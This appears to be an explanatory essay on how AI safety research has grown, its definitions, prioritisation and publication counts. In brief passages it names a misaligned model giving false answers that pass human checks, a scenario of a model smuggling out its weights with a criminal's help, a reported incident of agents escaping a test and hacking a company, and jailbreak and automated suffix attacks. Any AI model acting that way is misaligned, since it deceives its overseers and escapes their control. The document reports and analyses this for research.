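# Why AI safety research has grown, and whether its priority depends on how AI is deployed

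## What AI safety covers, and what it means to give it priority

AI safety is the field of research and practice that tries to prevent harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. It covers chatbots that give wrong medical advice, criminals who use AI to write malware, and the possibility that future systems permanently escape human control. Universities, AI companies, government institutes and charities all do work under that name. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, searched mainly peer-reviewed research in late 2023 and found that the number of papers per year had been growing since 2016. People in the field disagree about what AI safety covers and how much it matters for a particular model in a particular use. The second disagreement is hard to follow without knowing which definition each side uses.

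### The broad and the narrow definition

On the broad definition, AI safety includes any project that aims to prevent or reduce any harm from the development or use of AI systems, from biased hiring software to an AI-assisted attack on a power grid. On the narrow definition, the field deals only or mainly with catastrophes that advanced future systems might cause, above all existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) calls these the Safety Conception and the Catastrophic Conception, and argues for the broad one.

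Harding and Kirk-Giannini's evidence on who holds which definition comes mostly from self-descriptions. They find broad wording in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2016 paper that set much of the field's early technical agenda, and in statements by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the US AI Safety Institute. They find narrow wording at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which played a large part in founding the field, and on the AI Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss technical work. They think many researchers would probably accept the broad definition if asked, yet in practice the field often treats bias or privacy as marginal.

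Some documents fall in between. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define a safe system broadly, as one unlikely to cause harm through either misuse or malfunction. But their assessment, which governments commissioned after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, covers only "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capability. It leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact, all of which the 2025 edition covered. It still includes topics that aren't existential, such as AI-generated scams and the job prospects of young writers. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) instead reserves "safety" for settings without an adversary, so a hacker's misuse of a model counts as a security problem.

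Harding and Kirk-Giannini object that the narrow definition leaves out too much of what safety researchers do, since most technical work consists of experiments on existing models and applies to small harms as well as large ones. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text its developers trained it on, and a definition that puts the two in separate fields hides this connection. They also object that a community organised around future catastrophes would give other work lower priority before assessing it, and would keep people who know about other harms out of policy discussions. If two teams ran the same experiment, only the team that added a claim about future systems would get credit for safety research. Companies could also talk about safety in the distant future while resisting regulation now.

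Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh add that the narrow framing can alienate people who doubt the forecasts of extinction but would support safety measures on other grounds. They reviewed 383 papers, from searches that closed in November 2023, and found that the largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, a fairly ordinary reliability problem. This is partly because they searched mainly databases of peer-reviewed work, with "robust" among the search terms, and did not cover the online forums where much of the discussion of catastrophe takes place, a gap they acknowledge.

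The best argument for treating catastrophes separately is that they need a different method, because nobody can wait to observe severe harm before deciding how to prevent it. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) give this reason for covering only severe harm in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which describes Google DeepMind's approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI). They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the top one per cent of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) places the limit at existential disasters, which leave nobody in a position to learn from them, whereas humanity can eventually recover from a catastrophe. This is a good reason to have specialists in severe harm, but a weaker reason to reserve the name "AI safety" for their work.

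The broad definition might lower the priority of work on catastrophes. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that such work would have to compete on its merits, and would still come first if it reduced more harm than the alternatives, which they doubt. Their reply holds for a community that ranks projects by expected harm reduction, but a real one might drift towards harms it can already measure and neglect unprecedented dangers regardless of merit. Nerlich (2024), in *AI safety*, reports the opposite complaint from others, that a term covering everything from nuclear weapons to workforce skills may end up meaning nothing. The broad definition does exclude some work, though. Harding and Kirk-Giannini leave out work on who may legitimately hold power over AI, on justice for people whom AI has already harmed, and on systems that promote human flourishing, unless the work also aims to reduce harm.

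### Four kinds of harm

Shah and colleagues sort harms by who, if anyone, means ill, since each case calls for different countermeasures.

Misuse is harm that a person causes on purpose with the system's help, as when a hacker uses a model to attack critical infrastructure. Misalignment is a system's pursuit of aims that its developers or users did not intend. Shah and colleagues describe it as the system "knowingly" causing harm against the developer's intent. In their example, a model gives confident answers that pass human checks, although it has the information that they are false. They use "knowingly" very loosely, so that it covers even a bias that the model learned in training and follows by something like instinct. An accident, which they call a mistake, happens when the system does not know that its output will do damage. For example, an agent running a power grid might overload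 a line because it has no record that the line needs maintenance. Harm to society at large arises from the combined actions of many people, organisations and systems, and correcting any one of them would not have prevented it. Bengio and colleagues call such risks systemic, and discuss falling demand for early-career workers and the loss of critical thinking among people who rely on AI tools.

The hardest distinction to draw is between accidents and misalignment, because a false answer looks the same from outside whether or not the model had the information to correct it. Bengio and colleagues classify both as malfunctions. The distinction still matters because it affects the remedy. Testing and other standard safety engineering work well where there is no adversary, so Shah and colleagues expect severe harm from accidents to be much less likely than from misuse or misalignment. The kinds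 of risk can also combine, as in one of their scenarios, where a misaligned system recruits a criminal to help it smuggle out its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model.

### Model, system and deployment context

A model is the trained program by itself. A system combines one or more models with the interface, filters, tools and other software that make them usable. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat window, content processing and web access. An agent is a system that takes actions with tools, such as running code or using websites, as well as answering in text. Deployment means putting a model to use, and the deployment context is who uses the system, for what, with which tools and permissions, and under what checks.

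A company can deploy an AI system without releasing it to the public. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. Such a system is past the prototype stage and does real work. Companies often accept weaker safeguards in-house because the users are employees, and they may let the system read private code or launch the training of other models. Stix and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, describe internally deployed systems as the least transparent to the AI research community. According to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), one of the hardest questions about the European Union's AI Act is whether it covers these systems.

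Comparing the same model in three settings shows the effect of context. In an office, it summarises text. At a company's help desk, it serves customers and has access to their accounts. In the laboratory of the firm that built it, it writes and runs code with access to the network.

| | Summariser | Customer-service agent | Laboratory coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools and permissions | None; it returns text | Reads and changes account records | Runs programs, edits code, uses the network |
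| Source of the input | An office worker | Anyone who opens a chat, fraudsters included | Researchers, and whatever the agent downloads |
| A bad outcome | A reader acts on a false summary | A stranger obtains a customer's data or money | The agent damages the firm's systems or breaks into someone else's |
| Who might notice | A reader who checks the original | The customer or the company | Staff; outsiders only if the firm tells them |

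The model has the same weights in all three places, so whatever it learned in training is the same too. If it can find security holes in software, it has that ability on the office worker's desk, where nobody asks for it. If training left it with a habit of reporting success when it has failed, it has that habit everywhere, although the habit may show in one setting and stay hidden in another. The settings differ in how far an output can reach and how much time a person has to stop it. An invented fact in a summary does nothing until somebody reads and believes it, but the coding agent may act on one at once by deleting the wrong files. Bengio and colleagues say agents carry greater risk because people have less chance to step in before a failure does damage. Participants at a US National Science Foundation workshop made the same point with a robot that spills water, which is a small matter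 in a laboratory and a worse one in the home of somebody who needs care. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) records agreement on this among people who defined safety in different ways.

The example simplifies in two ways. A system without tools can still do harm, because a reader can carry out dangerous instructions or a doctor can trust a bad summary. And a real laboratory might well run a "helpful-only" version, a somewhat different model that complies with any request. The example keeps the weights fixed to isolate the effect of context.

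### What it means to give something priority

To say that AI safety deserves priority is to claim that the next year of work, or the next million dollars, would do more good there than elsewhere. That claim rests partly on risk, which Bengio and colleagues define as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. For a single model, the relevant measure is usually marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond what people could already do. But even a large risk is a poor thing to work on if the work would not reduce it.

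The careers charity 80,000 Hours makes this explicit. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* splits the expected good from one extra worker into three factors:

$$\frac{\text{good done}}{\text{extra worker}}=\frac{\text{good done}}{\text{share of problem solved}}\times\frac{\text{share of problem solved}}{\text{\% increase in effort}}\times\frac{\text{\% increase in effort}}{\text{extra worker}}$$

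Multiplying scale, solvability and neglectedness gives the good that one more worker would do, because the middle terms cancel. Suppose the expected damage from hazard A is a hundred times that from hazard B, but ten times as many people already work on A, and doubling the effort on A would solve only a tenth as large a share of it. One more worker would then do the same good on either, since 100 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1. The charity gives ageing as an example. Ageing lies behind almost two thirds of the world's ill health and few institutes work on its causes, but many scientists believe it is very hard to do anything about.

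Two of these factors leave a lot of room for disagreement. 80,000 Hours says solvability is typically the hardest to score, because it requires guessing about the future. Scale depends on values as well as facts. The charity gives great weight to future generations, so it ranks extinction risks higher. A reader who gives future generations less weight will get a different ranking from the same evidence.

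Another question is whether the work can wait. In a 2014 essay, the philosopher Toby Ord compared planners to short-sighted people, who can't see distant things clearly. Someone who spends ten years on one way of making AI safe may discover that the danger lay elsewhere, or that ordinary AI research would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth the value of the same research done later. He thought other work gains from an early start, including correcting a wrong course, training and recruiting people, and research that must go through many stages in sequence. He also added an argument for starting early from Owen Cotton-Barratt's technical report on allocating risk mitigation across time. If the danger comes sooner than expected, each extra hour of early work counts for more because few people will have worked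 on the problem by then.

Ord based his advice on AI partly on surveys that put human-level AI around 2040 or 2050, which gave him 25 to 35 years before most of the risk. His reasoning still applies if those dates change, but the weight of each part depends on the expected date. In his later essay *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that nobody knows when AI will transform the world, and that plans should take this uncertainty seriously.

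So a problem's importance does not determine its urgency. Learning to supervise systems far more capable than any person may matter enormously, but some of that work may be able to wait without loss if researchers will understand the systems better later and still have time to act. A flaw that lets the customer-service agent reveal account balances matters much less, but the company has to fix it this week if the agent launches on Monday. The deadline is firmer when a developer publishes a model's weights, because it cannot recall them afterwards. Bengio and colleagues call the general difficulty the "evidence dilemma", in which governments may lock in ineffective measures if they act early but leave people exposed if they wait for proof.

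People who work on AI safety, or criticise it, hold five main views on what should take priority. Some hold that safety depends mainly on where and how people use a model, so the same model may need few safeguards when it summarises text and many when it is used in a laboratory. Others think work on superhuman AI can wait until such systems are closer and researchers know more about them. Supporters of capability thresholds, which are stated levels of dangerous ability, want developers to strengthen safeguards as tests show a model reaching each level. Another group would put the main effort before release, while the developer still controls the model and can change it. Some would start with harms that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination, fraud, loss of privacy and wrong advice.

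## How much AI safety research has grown since 2019

AI safety research is a much larger field than it was in 2019, though how much larger depends on what one counts. Safety papers at the leading machine-learning conferences have increased about a hundredfold since 2019, while articles that meet a much broader definition roughly quadrupled between 2018 and 2023. Full-time jobs at safety organisations nearly tripled between 2022 and 2025.

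### Papers at the three main conferences

Machine-learning researchers publish much of their most respected work at three annual conferences: the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS). In 2026 a team of researchers used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to classify all 55,794 papers accepted at these conferences since 2019, based on their titles and abstracts. There were four classes: AI safety, meaning work on frontier models and misalignment; truthfulness, reliability and explanation; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. Only the first class counts as safety in the results, so this definition is closer to the narrow one, although the team did not try to score each paper's relevance to existential risk.

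| Conference year | Safety papers | Safety as a share of all papers | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 8.3% | 11,979 |

Safety papers rose most sharply in 2024, increasing 3.7-fold while the conferences as a whole grew 1.35-fold. If safety had kept its 2023 share, it would have had about 136 papers in 2024, so the growth of the conferences accounts for about 35 of the 269 extra papers. Acceptance rates stayed between 20 and 30 per cent throughout, so the conferences did not become much easier to get into. In 2026, two conferences have already accepted more safety papers than all three did in 2025.

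The hundredfold increase is measured from just nine papers in 2019. If the model missed three other safety papers from that year, the true increase is about 83-fold, and if it wrongly included three of the nine, the increase is about 167-fold. Growth since 2023 is a more reliable measure, and in that time the number of safety papers has increased tenfold and their share more than fivefold.

The model labelled only nine of 2,701 papers from 2019 as safety research, so it can rarely have mistaken ordinary papers for safety papers that year. Even if all nine were mistakes, the same error rate would account for only about 40 of the 999 papers it labelled as safety research in 2026. The error rate may have risen, though, because the model saw only titles and abstracts, and researchers can change how they describe their work faster than they change the work itself. A paper on defending models against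 hostile inputs might have had an abstract about accuracy in 2019 and one about safety in 2026. The team concedes that the boundary between safety research and research on truthfulness, explanation and fairness is fuzzy.

Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, is the largest subfield, with 657 of the 2,328 safety papers. Alignment training, which tries to make models behave as their developers intend, has 457. Adversarial robustness, which is resistance to inputs designed to make a model fail, has 298, and red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its weaknesses, has 286. These four subfields make up 73 per cent of the total. Adversarial robustness was the largest from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. Safeguards have 199 papers, and scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI on tasks that people can't easily check, has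 164.

Some subjects that matter a great deal to people worried about catastrophe hardly appear at the conferences. In eight years the conferences accepted 34 papers on scheming and deception and nine on control, which means preventing a model from doing damage even if it is misaligned. They accepted five on "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave in order to study them, three on biological risk and two on the welfare of AI systems. They accepted 55 on tests for dangerous capabilities, a subject that had almost no papers at the start of the period. The numbers are low partly because a lot of safety work appears only in workshops, preprints, reports and blog posts, and people who write about policy (26 papers) have little reason to submit to a machine-learning conference.

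### Who writes the conference papers

The same team checked the full text of the safety papers for ties to a list of known safety organisations, training programmes and funders. Software searched the first page and the acknowledgments for names on the list, and a language model then removed matches that were only passing mentions. About 600 of some 2,300 papers had a tie. MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, led 48 papers, the Quebec institute Mila 46 and Google DeepMind 42, though the method was more likely to credit Mila than the companies. At least one co-author came from Google DeepMind on 107 papers, from OpenAI on 74 and from Anthropic on 51. Among philanthropic funders, Open Philanthropy has 120 credits, followed by the Long-Term Future Fund with ten and the Future of Life Institute with eight.

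In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a tie to a listed organisation or funder. By 2026, the share had fallen to 16 per cent, or 150 of the 954 papers whose text the team could retrieve. The size of the fall means little because each 2019 paper represents eleven percentage points, but the direction is harder to dispute. Papers with a tie increased thirtyfold, while papers without one rose from four to 804 and made up about 85 per cent of the total increase. The team estimates that it missed about a tenth of the ties, but correcting for that would still leave the 2026 share below a fifth.

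So most of the growth at these conferences came from people outside the established safety organisations. Those organisations' own output also rose every year, and they may have influenced some of the outside work. A professor may have taken up the subject after reading a paper from Anthropic or supervising a student who had been through a training programme, and neither influence would appear in the acknowledgments. The figures also don't show why people do this research. Someone who studies how users trick chatbots into breaking their rules may be worried about extinction, or may just find it an interesting problem with plenty of models to test.

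The team concludes that funders and programmes should now focus on improving the quality and relevance of research rather than adding researchers. This is only partly convincing. The newcomers may well have made another paper on red-teaming less valuable, but they have done little work on subjects such as control, where another capable researcher could still make a large difference.

### Articles worldwide, and the growth in China

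The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses a much broader definition. ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* describes safety research as work to make AI systems "effectively perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects" in real conditions. This includes robustness, explanation and bias as well as alignment. It leaves out most research on privacy and makes policy papers less likely to count. Staff at the centre labelled a sample of articles by hand. ETO used those labels to test a set of rules, many of them based on keywords, then trained a classifier on the rules' output and ran it on the English-language AI articles in its database.

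ETO treated publication year, along with keywords, as a clue to whether an article was about safety. If a recent date made the classifier more likely to label an article as safety research, some of the measured growth would be an artifact of the method.

ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* counted about 30,000 articles from 2017 to 2022, or 2 per cent of all AI research. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reported that safety made up 5 per cent of American AI papers and 1 per cent of Chinese ones from 2017 to 2021. ETO's definition of safety produced a larger share than a stricter one would have, even though the Georgetown centre might seem to have a reason to portray safety as neglected. Semafor pointed out that the centre had received over $100 million from Open Philanthropy.

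A year later the count had reached about 45,000 articles for 2018 to 2023, and ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reported an especially big jump in 2023. Safety's share of AI research was still about 2 per cent, but that figure pools six years of articles, so it doesn't show how the share changed from year to year. Safety research roughly quadrupled from 2017 to 2022, while ETO's *The state of global AI research* found that AI research as a whole more than doubled. Safety's share must therefore have been well above its 2017 level by 2022.

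The latest figures, in ETO's Research Almanac, cover 2019 to 2024. These are the five countries with the most articles:

| | Articles | Growth, 2019–2024 | Share of all safety articles | Share of the most-cited tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 66% | 21% | 30% |
| China | 6,772 | 365% | 12% | 16% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 139% | 5% | 5% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 119% | 4% | 6% |
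| India | 2,327 | 1,481% | 4% | 2% |

Researchers in China published more than four and a half times as many AI safety articles in 2024 as in 2019, while researchers in the United States published about 1.7 times as many. Among the ten countries with the highest output, output grew most slowly in the United States. The United States still has a larger total than China, and its articles have more citations on average (48, compared with 36).

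The Chinese figure is probably too low. ETO's *Documentation* says Chinese policies have made it hard to obtain data on Chinese-language publications, so the Almanac includes only articles with an English title or abstract. Comparisons between editions are also risky. The American share fell from 40 per cent in the first edition to 30 per cent in the second and 21 per cent in the third, but some of that fall may come from a change in the data. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* says the newest edition uses more accurate data on where authors work.

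Concordia AI, an organisation that follows AI safety in China, counts only technical papers on frontier AI. Its report *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) found nearly 15 a month over the preceding half-year, many of them from 11 key research groups. According to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026), Concordia's latest edition counts about 36 papers in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026. It lists 28 key groups, 20 of them at universities. Single months can be unusually busy, so the exact rate of growth is uncertain, but a rise from 15 to 57 is too large to dismiss as chance. The count also depends heavily on the definition used. ETO's total for China averages 94 articles a month from 2019 to 2024, several times what Concordia found near the end of that period.

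The number of AI safety papers from China has multiplied, but there are still few jobs in the field. In ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem*, Nick Corvino writes that, outside an underfunded doctoral track and a handful of posts, AI safety there is "more of a hobby" than a career. The state-backed Shanghai AI Lab, which also builds its own models, accounts for roughly one in ten of the papers in Concordia's database.

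### Full-time staff

The number of people working on AI safety, in full-time equivalents, grew from 400 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025, according to one estimate. Technical researchers doubled from about 300 to 600, and people in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work increased from 100 to 500. The researcher who made the estimate found organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, then judged how many staff each had from its website. His 2025 list has 70 technical organisations, two of them closed, and 45 non-technical ones.

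New government bodies account for much of the non-technical growth. The list includes 50 people at the European AI Office, 25 in non-technical work at the UK's AI Security Institute, and ten each at the American and Chinese institutes. None of the four existed in 2022. The Chinese positions may not be new jobs, since ChinaTalk describes that institute as a network of people already employed by universities and other state bodies.

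Commenters objected that the count covered only people at organisations that call themselves safety organisations. One of them, from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, argued that it left out many academics who work on safety more or less full-time in ordinary university departments. He added that many Chinese groups were missing and that his own centre had about 18 technical staff, not the ten listed. The researcher agreed with the main point.

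The list also overcounts some organisations. It credits the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence with 25 people, but a commenter from the centre thought perhaps a quarter of them did relevant work. Apart Research appears twice, once with ten staff and once with 40. Mistakes like these make the total of 1,100 very rough, but the omission of academics is probably the bigger problem. The conference data support the objection, since more than 800 of this year's safety papers have no recorded tie to a safety organisation. The estimate is best read as the size of the dedicated profession, which is much smaller than the number of people who do some safety research.

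### Why the counts differ

Safety makes up 8.3 per cent of research at the conferences but only about 2 per cent in ETO's data, even though ETO uses a broader definition. Most of the difference comes from the dates covered. The higher figure is for 2026 alone, while ETO's pools several earlier years. From 2019 to 2024, the conferences accepted 585 safety papers out of 31,566, or 1.9 per cent.

ETO's figures allow a rough estimate of safety's share of AI research over the same six years. If 11,829 American articles are 21 per cent of the safety total, there are about 56,000 safety articles. ETO also says that nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine make up roughly a tenth of AI research, which implies about two million AI articles. Safety's share would then be a little under 3 per cent. Over the same period, the broader definition gives the larger share, as expected.

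The big jump also appears in different years in the two sources, 2023 for ETO and 2024 for the conferences. Conference review may account for some of this difference, because authors usually submit papers months before a conference meets, so some of the papers in the 2024 count date from 2023.

Conference counts miss a lot of work. *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022) gathered 707 full-length manuscripts on alignment from the preprint server arXiv, whereas the three conferences accepted 114 safety papers from 2019 to 2022. The two collections cover different years and use different definitions, so the ratio between them doesn't measure how much the conferences missed. The 2022 study also found that subfields favour different ways of communicating, so a conference count can distort the mix of topics as well as the total. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, an annual survey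 of the field, went through every alignment paper on arXiv, every post on the AI Alignment Forum and a year's worth of Twitter.

Some of the growth in conference papers probably comes from researchers submitting work they would once have posted on forums, which raises the count without any increase in research. This is unlikely to be the main reason for the growth, because most of the new conference papers have no recorded tie to the organisations whose staff would be likely to use those forums, and because ETO's much larger collection also grew.

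### In what sense AI safety is popular

Many more people now work on AI safety, and it has grown faster than AI research as a whole, but it is still a small part of the field. One in twelve papers that ICLR and ICML accepted in 2026 was about safety, and even under the broad definition, safety made up only a few per cent of AI research up to 2024. ETO counted more than 130,000 articles on large language models from 2019 to 2024, over twice the number on safety, and annual output on language models grew by 886 per cent.

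Safety articles seem to get more attention than most AI articles. In ETO's data for 2018 to 2023, they averaged 28 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles overall, although a few very famous papers can raise an average like that. Attendance at safety events has been more modest. The organisers of a safety meet-up at ICLR reported that similar events at the three conferences in 2023 and 2024 had drawn 150 to 300 people each, while the conferences accepted more than 15,000 papers over those two years.

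## Why interest rose in 2023 and 2024, and again in 2026

The release of ChatGPT, and of language models that researchers outside the large companies could experiment on, most likely caused the jump in safety papers at the 2024 conferences. Most of the government action and the best-known resignations of that period came too late to have caused it. A second surge of interest began in July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test and hacked another company. So far this surge has led to petitions, political meetings and news coverage rather than papers.

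### Which events came early enough

The submission deadlines for the 2024 conferences were 28 September 2023 (ICLR), 1 February 2024 (ICML) and 22 May 2024 (NeurIPS). Events after a deadline cannot have prompted the papers submitted to that conference. Events in the few weeks before it can have prompted very few of them, because experiments usually take months.

| Event | Date | Time before ICLR deadline | Time before ICML deadline | Time before NeurIPS deadline |
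|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release of ChatGPT | 30 November 2022 | 10 months | 14 months | Nearly 18 months |
| Statement on extinction risk | 30 May 2023 | 4 months | 8 months | Nearly 12 months |
| Release of Llama 2, an open-weight model | 18 July 2023 | 10 weeks | 6 months | 10 months |
| Bletchley summit; UK safety institute | November 2023 | Too late | 3 months | 6 months |
| US safety institute | February 2024 | Too late | Too late | 3 months |
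| Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI | May 2024 | Too late | Too late | About a week |
| Seoul summit | 21 May 2024 | Too late | Too late | 1 day |
| Letter from AI company staff | June 2024 | Too late | Too late | Too late |

The date of ChatGPT's release also explains why the jump came in 2024 rather than 2023. Authors submitted ICLR 2023 papers in September 2022, two months before the release, and ICML 2023 papers eight weeks after it. The 2024 conferences were the first for which every author had time to react.

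The most prominent early warning also came early enough to have contributed to the rise in interest. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most respected researchers in the field, signed it too, and TIME printed it in full. The statement may well have led professors who had thought the subject fanciful to reconsider it.

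Governments acted later, and by the time the UK held the first summit at Bletchley Park, ICLR's deadline had passed and researchers who wanted to respond at ICML had three months. The British government had announced the summit in June 2023, so some researchers may have anticipated it, but news of a future meeting is a weak reason to start a project. Nerlich dates the launch of the US institute to February 2024 and also lists the European Parliament's approval of the AI Act and a United Nations resolution on safe AI, both in March 2024. Safety's share of conference papers doubled between 2024 and 2026, and all of these events happened early enough that they could have contributed to that rise.

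The 2024 resignations can't have affected that year's papers. Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team for controlling superhuman AI, left in May and said that safety had taken a back seat to products, as Hindustan Times' *The road to rogue AI, and the technical shortcut behind it* recounts. In June, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published a letter asking for the right to criticise their employers.

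This test is imperfect because the conference count relied on titles and abstracts, and authors can rewrite an abstract after a conference accepts their paper. The Bletchley summit may therefore have changed how some authors described their ICLR papers, though not the research itself. Counting ICLR 2024 papers separately would be a better test than the yearly total, because neither summit can have influenced the research submitted there.

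### ChatGPT and models that outsiders could study

Nerlich searched the news database Nexis and found that mentions of "AI safety" in English-language news also rose sharply shortly after ChatGPT's release. She traces the start of the increase to 2015, when prominent researchers signed an open letter calling for safety research and a group including Sam Altman and Elon Musk founded OpenAI. A search for the phrase misses earlier articles that discussed the same worries in other words, so the true rise in coverage was probably less abrupt.

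ChatGPT could have led to more papers by making the subject famous and by drawing attention to a kind of system that researchers could now study for themselves. Developers had mostly kept their best language models private or sold limited access to them. But Meta published the weights of Llama 2 in July 2023, and other companies published weights too. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can look inside a model, retrain it or attack it.

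Widespread chatbot use and access to model weights made some research on attacks possible. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested models against 1,405 prompts that people had written to get chatbots to break their rules. Few such prompts would exist if millions of people hadn't been using chatbots. The researchers also used an automatic attack that adds a string of text to a request and repeatedly improves it by calculating which changes make the model more likely to comply. That calculation requires the weights of at least one model, though the finished string may work on others.

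Universities may also have taken up this work because it was still within their budgets. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* notes that less than a decade ago, an academic could train a language model on a handful of chips. Few academics can now afford to build a model that rivals the companies' best, but a doctoral student can still find out how one of those models fails.

The topics of the papers fit this explanation, since most safety papers are on subjects such as interpretability and red-teaming, which need a model to work on. But machine-learning conferences favour experiments on any subject, so the mix of topics might have been similar if fame had been the only cause. Yearly counts also cannot separate the effects of fame and access, because Llama 2 came out less than eight months after ChatGPT.

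### Money and a close-knit community

ChatGPT can't explain the growth from 2019 to 2022, and funding is the obvious candidate. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that over the past decade, wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars on charities and grants to urge elite institutions to take existential risk from AI seriously. This spending paid to train people who went on to work in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the US government.

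Shazeda Ahmed and her co-authors centre their account on this network. They argue that people interested in existential risk, the long-term future and effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, have formed a single "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. A summary of a talk Ahmed gave at CITP, Princeton's centre for technology policy, says the community is sustained by career advice, web forums, forecasts of AI progress, research and prize competitions. A student might join a reading group, take career advice from the same network, get a job at an AI company and judge new papers by what people say on the forums. Members then carry the community's assumptions into industry, academia and policy. Ahmed and her co-authors think that moral convictions and factual claims have fused in this community, and that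 outsiders need to understand how this happened before they can evaluate the claims.

Ahmed goes further in the podcast episode *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*. By the hosts' summary, she thinks the community keeps reproducing its own sense of urgency, much of it out of American hostility to China. People sympathetic to the field accept part of the criticism. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* says that AI safety has traditionally excluded the public by design, and that most discussion has been among researchers, executives and the policymakers they could reach.

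The main reply is that most recent papers have no recorded tie to this community's organisations or funders. Ahmed's account is partly consistent with this, because it concerns influence, which can exist without a recorded tie. But the community was well established before 2023, so its steady influence doesn't explain a sudden jump. Nor does American fear of China explain why safety research has grown so fast in China.

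The timing of donations also suggests that money was not the main cause of the jump. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, the charity of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, gave the community a lot of money. It collapsed with his exchange that November, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. Papers multiplied after this major new donor had disappeared, although a grant from 2022 could easily have led to a paper in 2024. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which had done much to start the discussion of AI risk, closed in April 2024, in the middle of the boom.

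Public money came later still, when the UK's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund for research on making AI systems behave as intended, in July 2025 with about £15 million. Papers for ICLR 2026 were due two months later, so the fund could have paid for very little of the research in the conference count.

The community probably supplied many of the questions newcomers took up after ChatGPT. Checking which papers newcomers cite and who taught them would be a better test of this than reading their acknowledgments.

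### How much of the growth is relabelling

Another possibility is that researchers kept doing the same work and began to call it safety. Ren and colleagues call one version of this "safetywashing", which means presenting an improvement in general ability as an improvement in safety. They say it can happen because work by a well-known safety researcher gets the label by association, because companies want to look responsible, or because applicants want to please funders.

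Their study concerns benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for scoring models. They took 26 chat models and collected their scores on 12 benchmarks of general ability, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common-sense reasoning. They put the scores in a table $B$, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescaled every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then calculated $PC_1$, the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differed most. This one combination captured 70.8 per cent of the variation, so they used it to measure each model's general ability:

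$$\text{capabilities score}_i=(B\cdot PC_1)_i$$

For each safety benchmark, Ren and colleagues ranked the models by safety score and by capabilities score and compared the two rankings. A correlation of 100 per cent means the rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means more capable models tend to do worse on safety. Benchmarks of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another, so a safety benchmark that correlates about that strongly with capabilities is hard to distinguish from another capabilities test. They counted any correlation below 40 per cent as low.

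| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | The model understands long texts (used in scalable oversight) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | It recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers that people prefer (used for alignment) | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
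| GCG | It resists automatically generated attacks | −28.4% |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't simply repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the benchmarks correlated closely with general ability. A company could raise its scores on those by training a larger model and then advertise the result as progress on safety.

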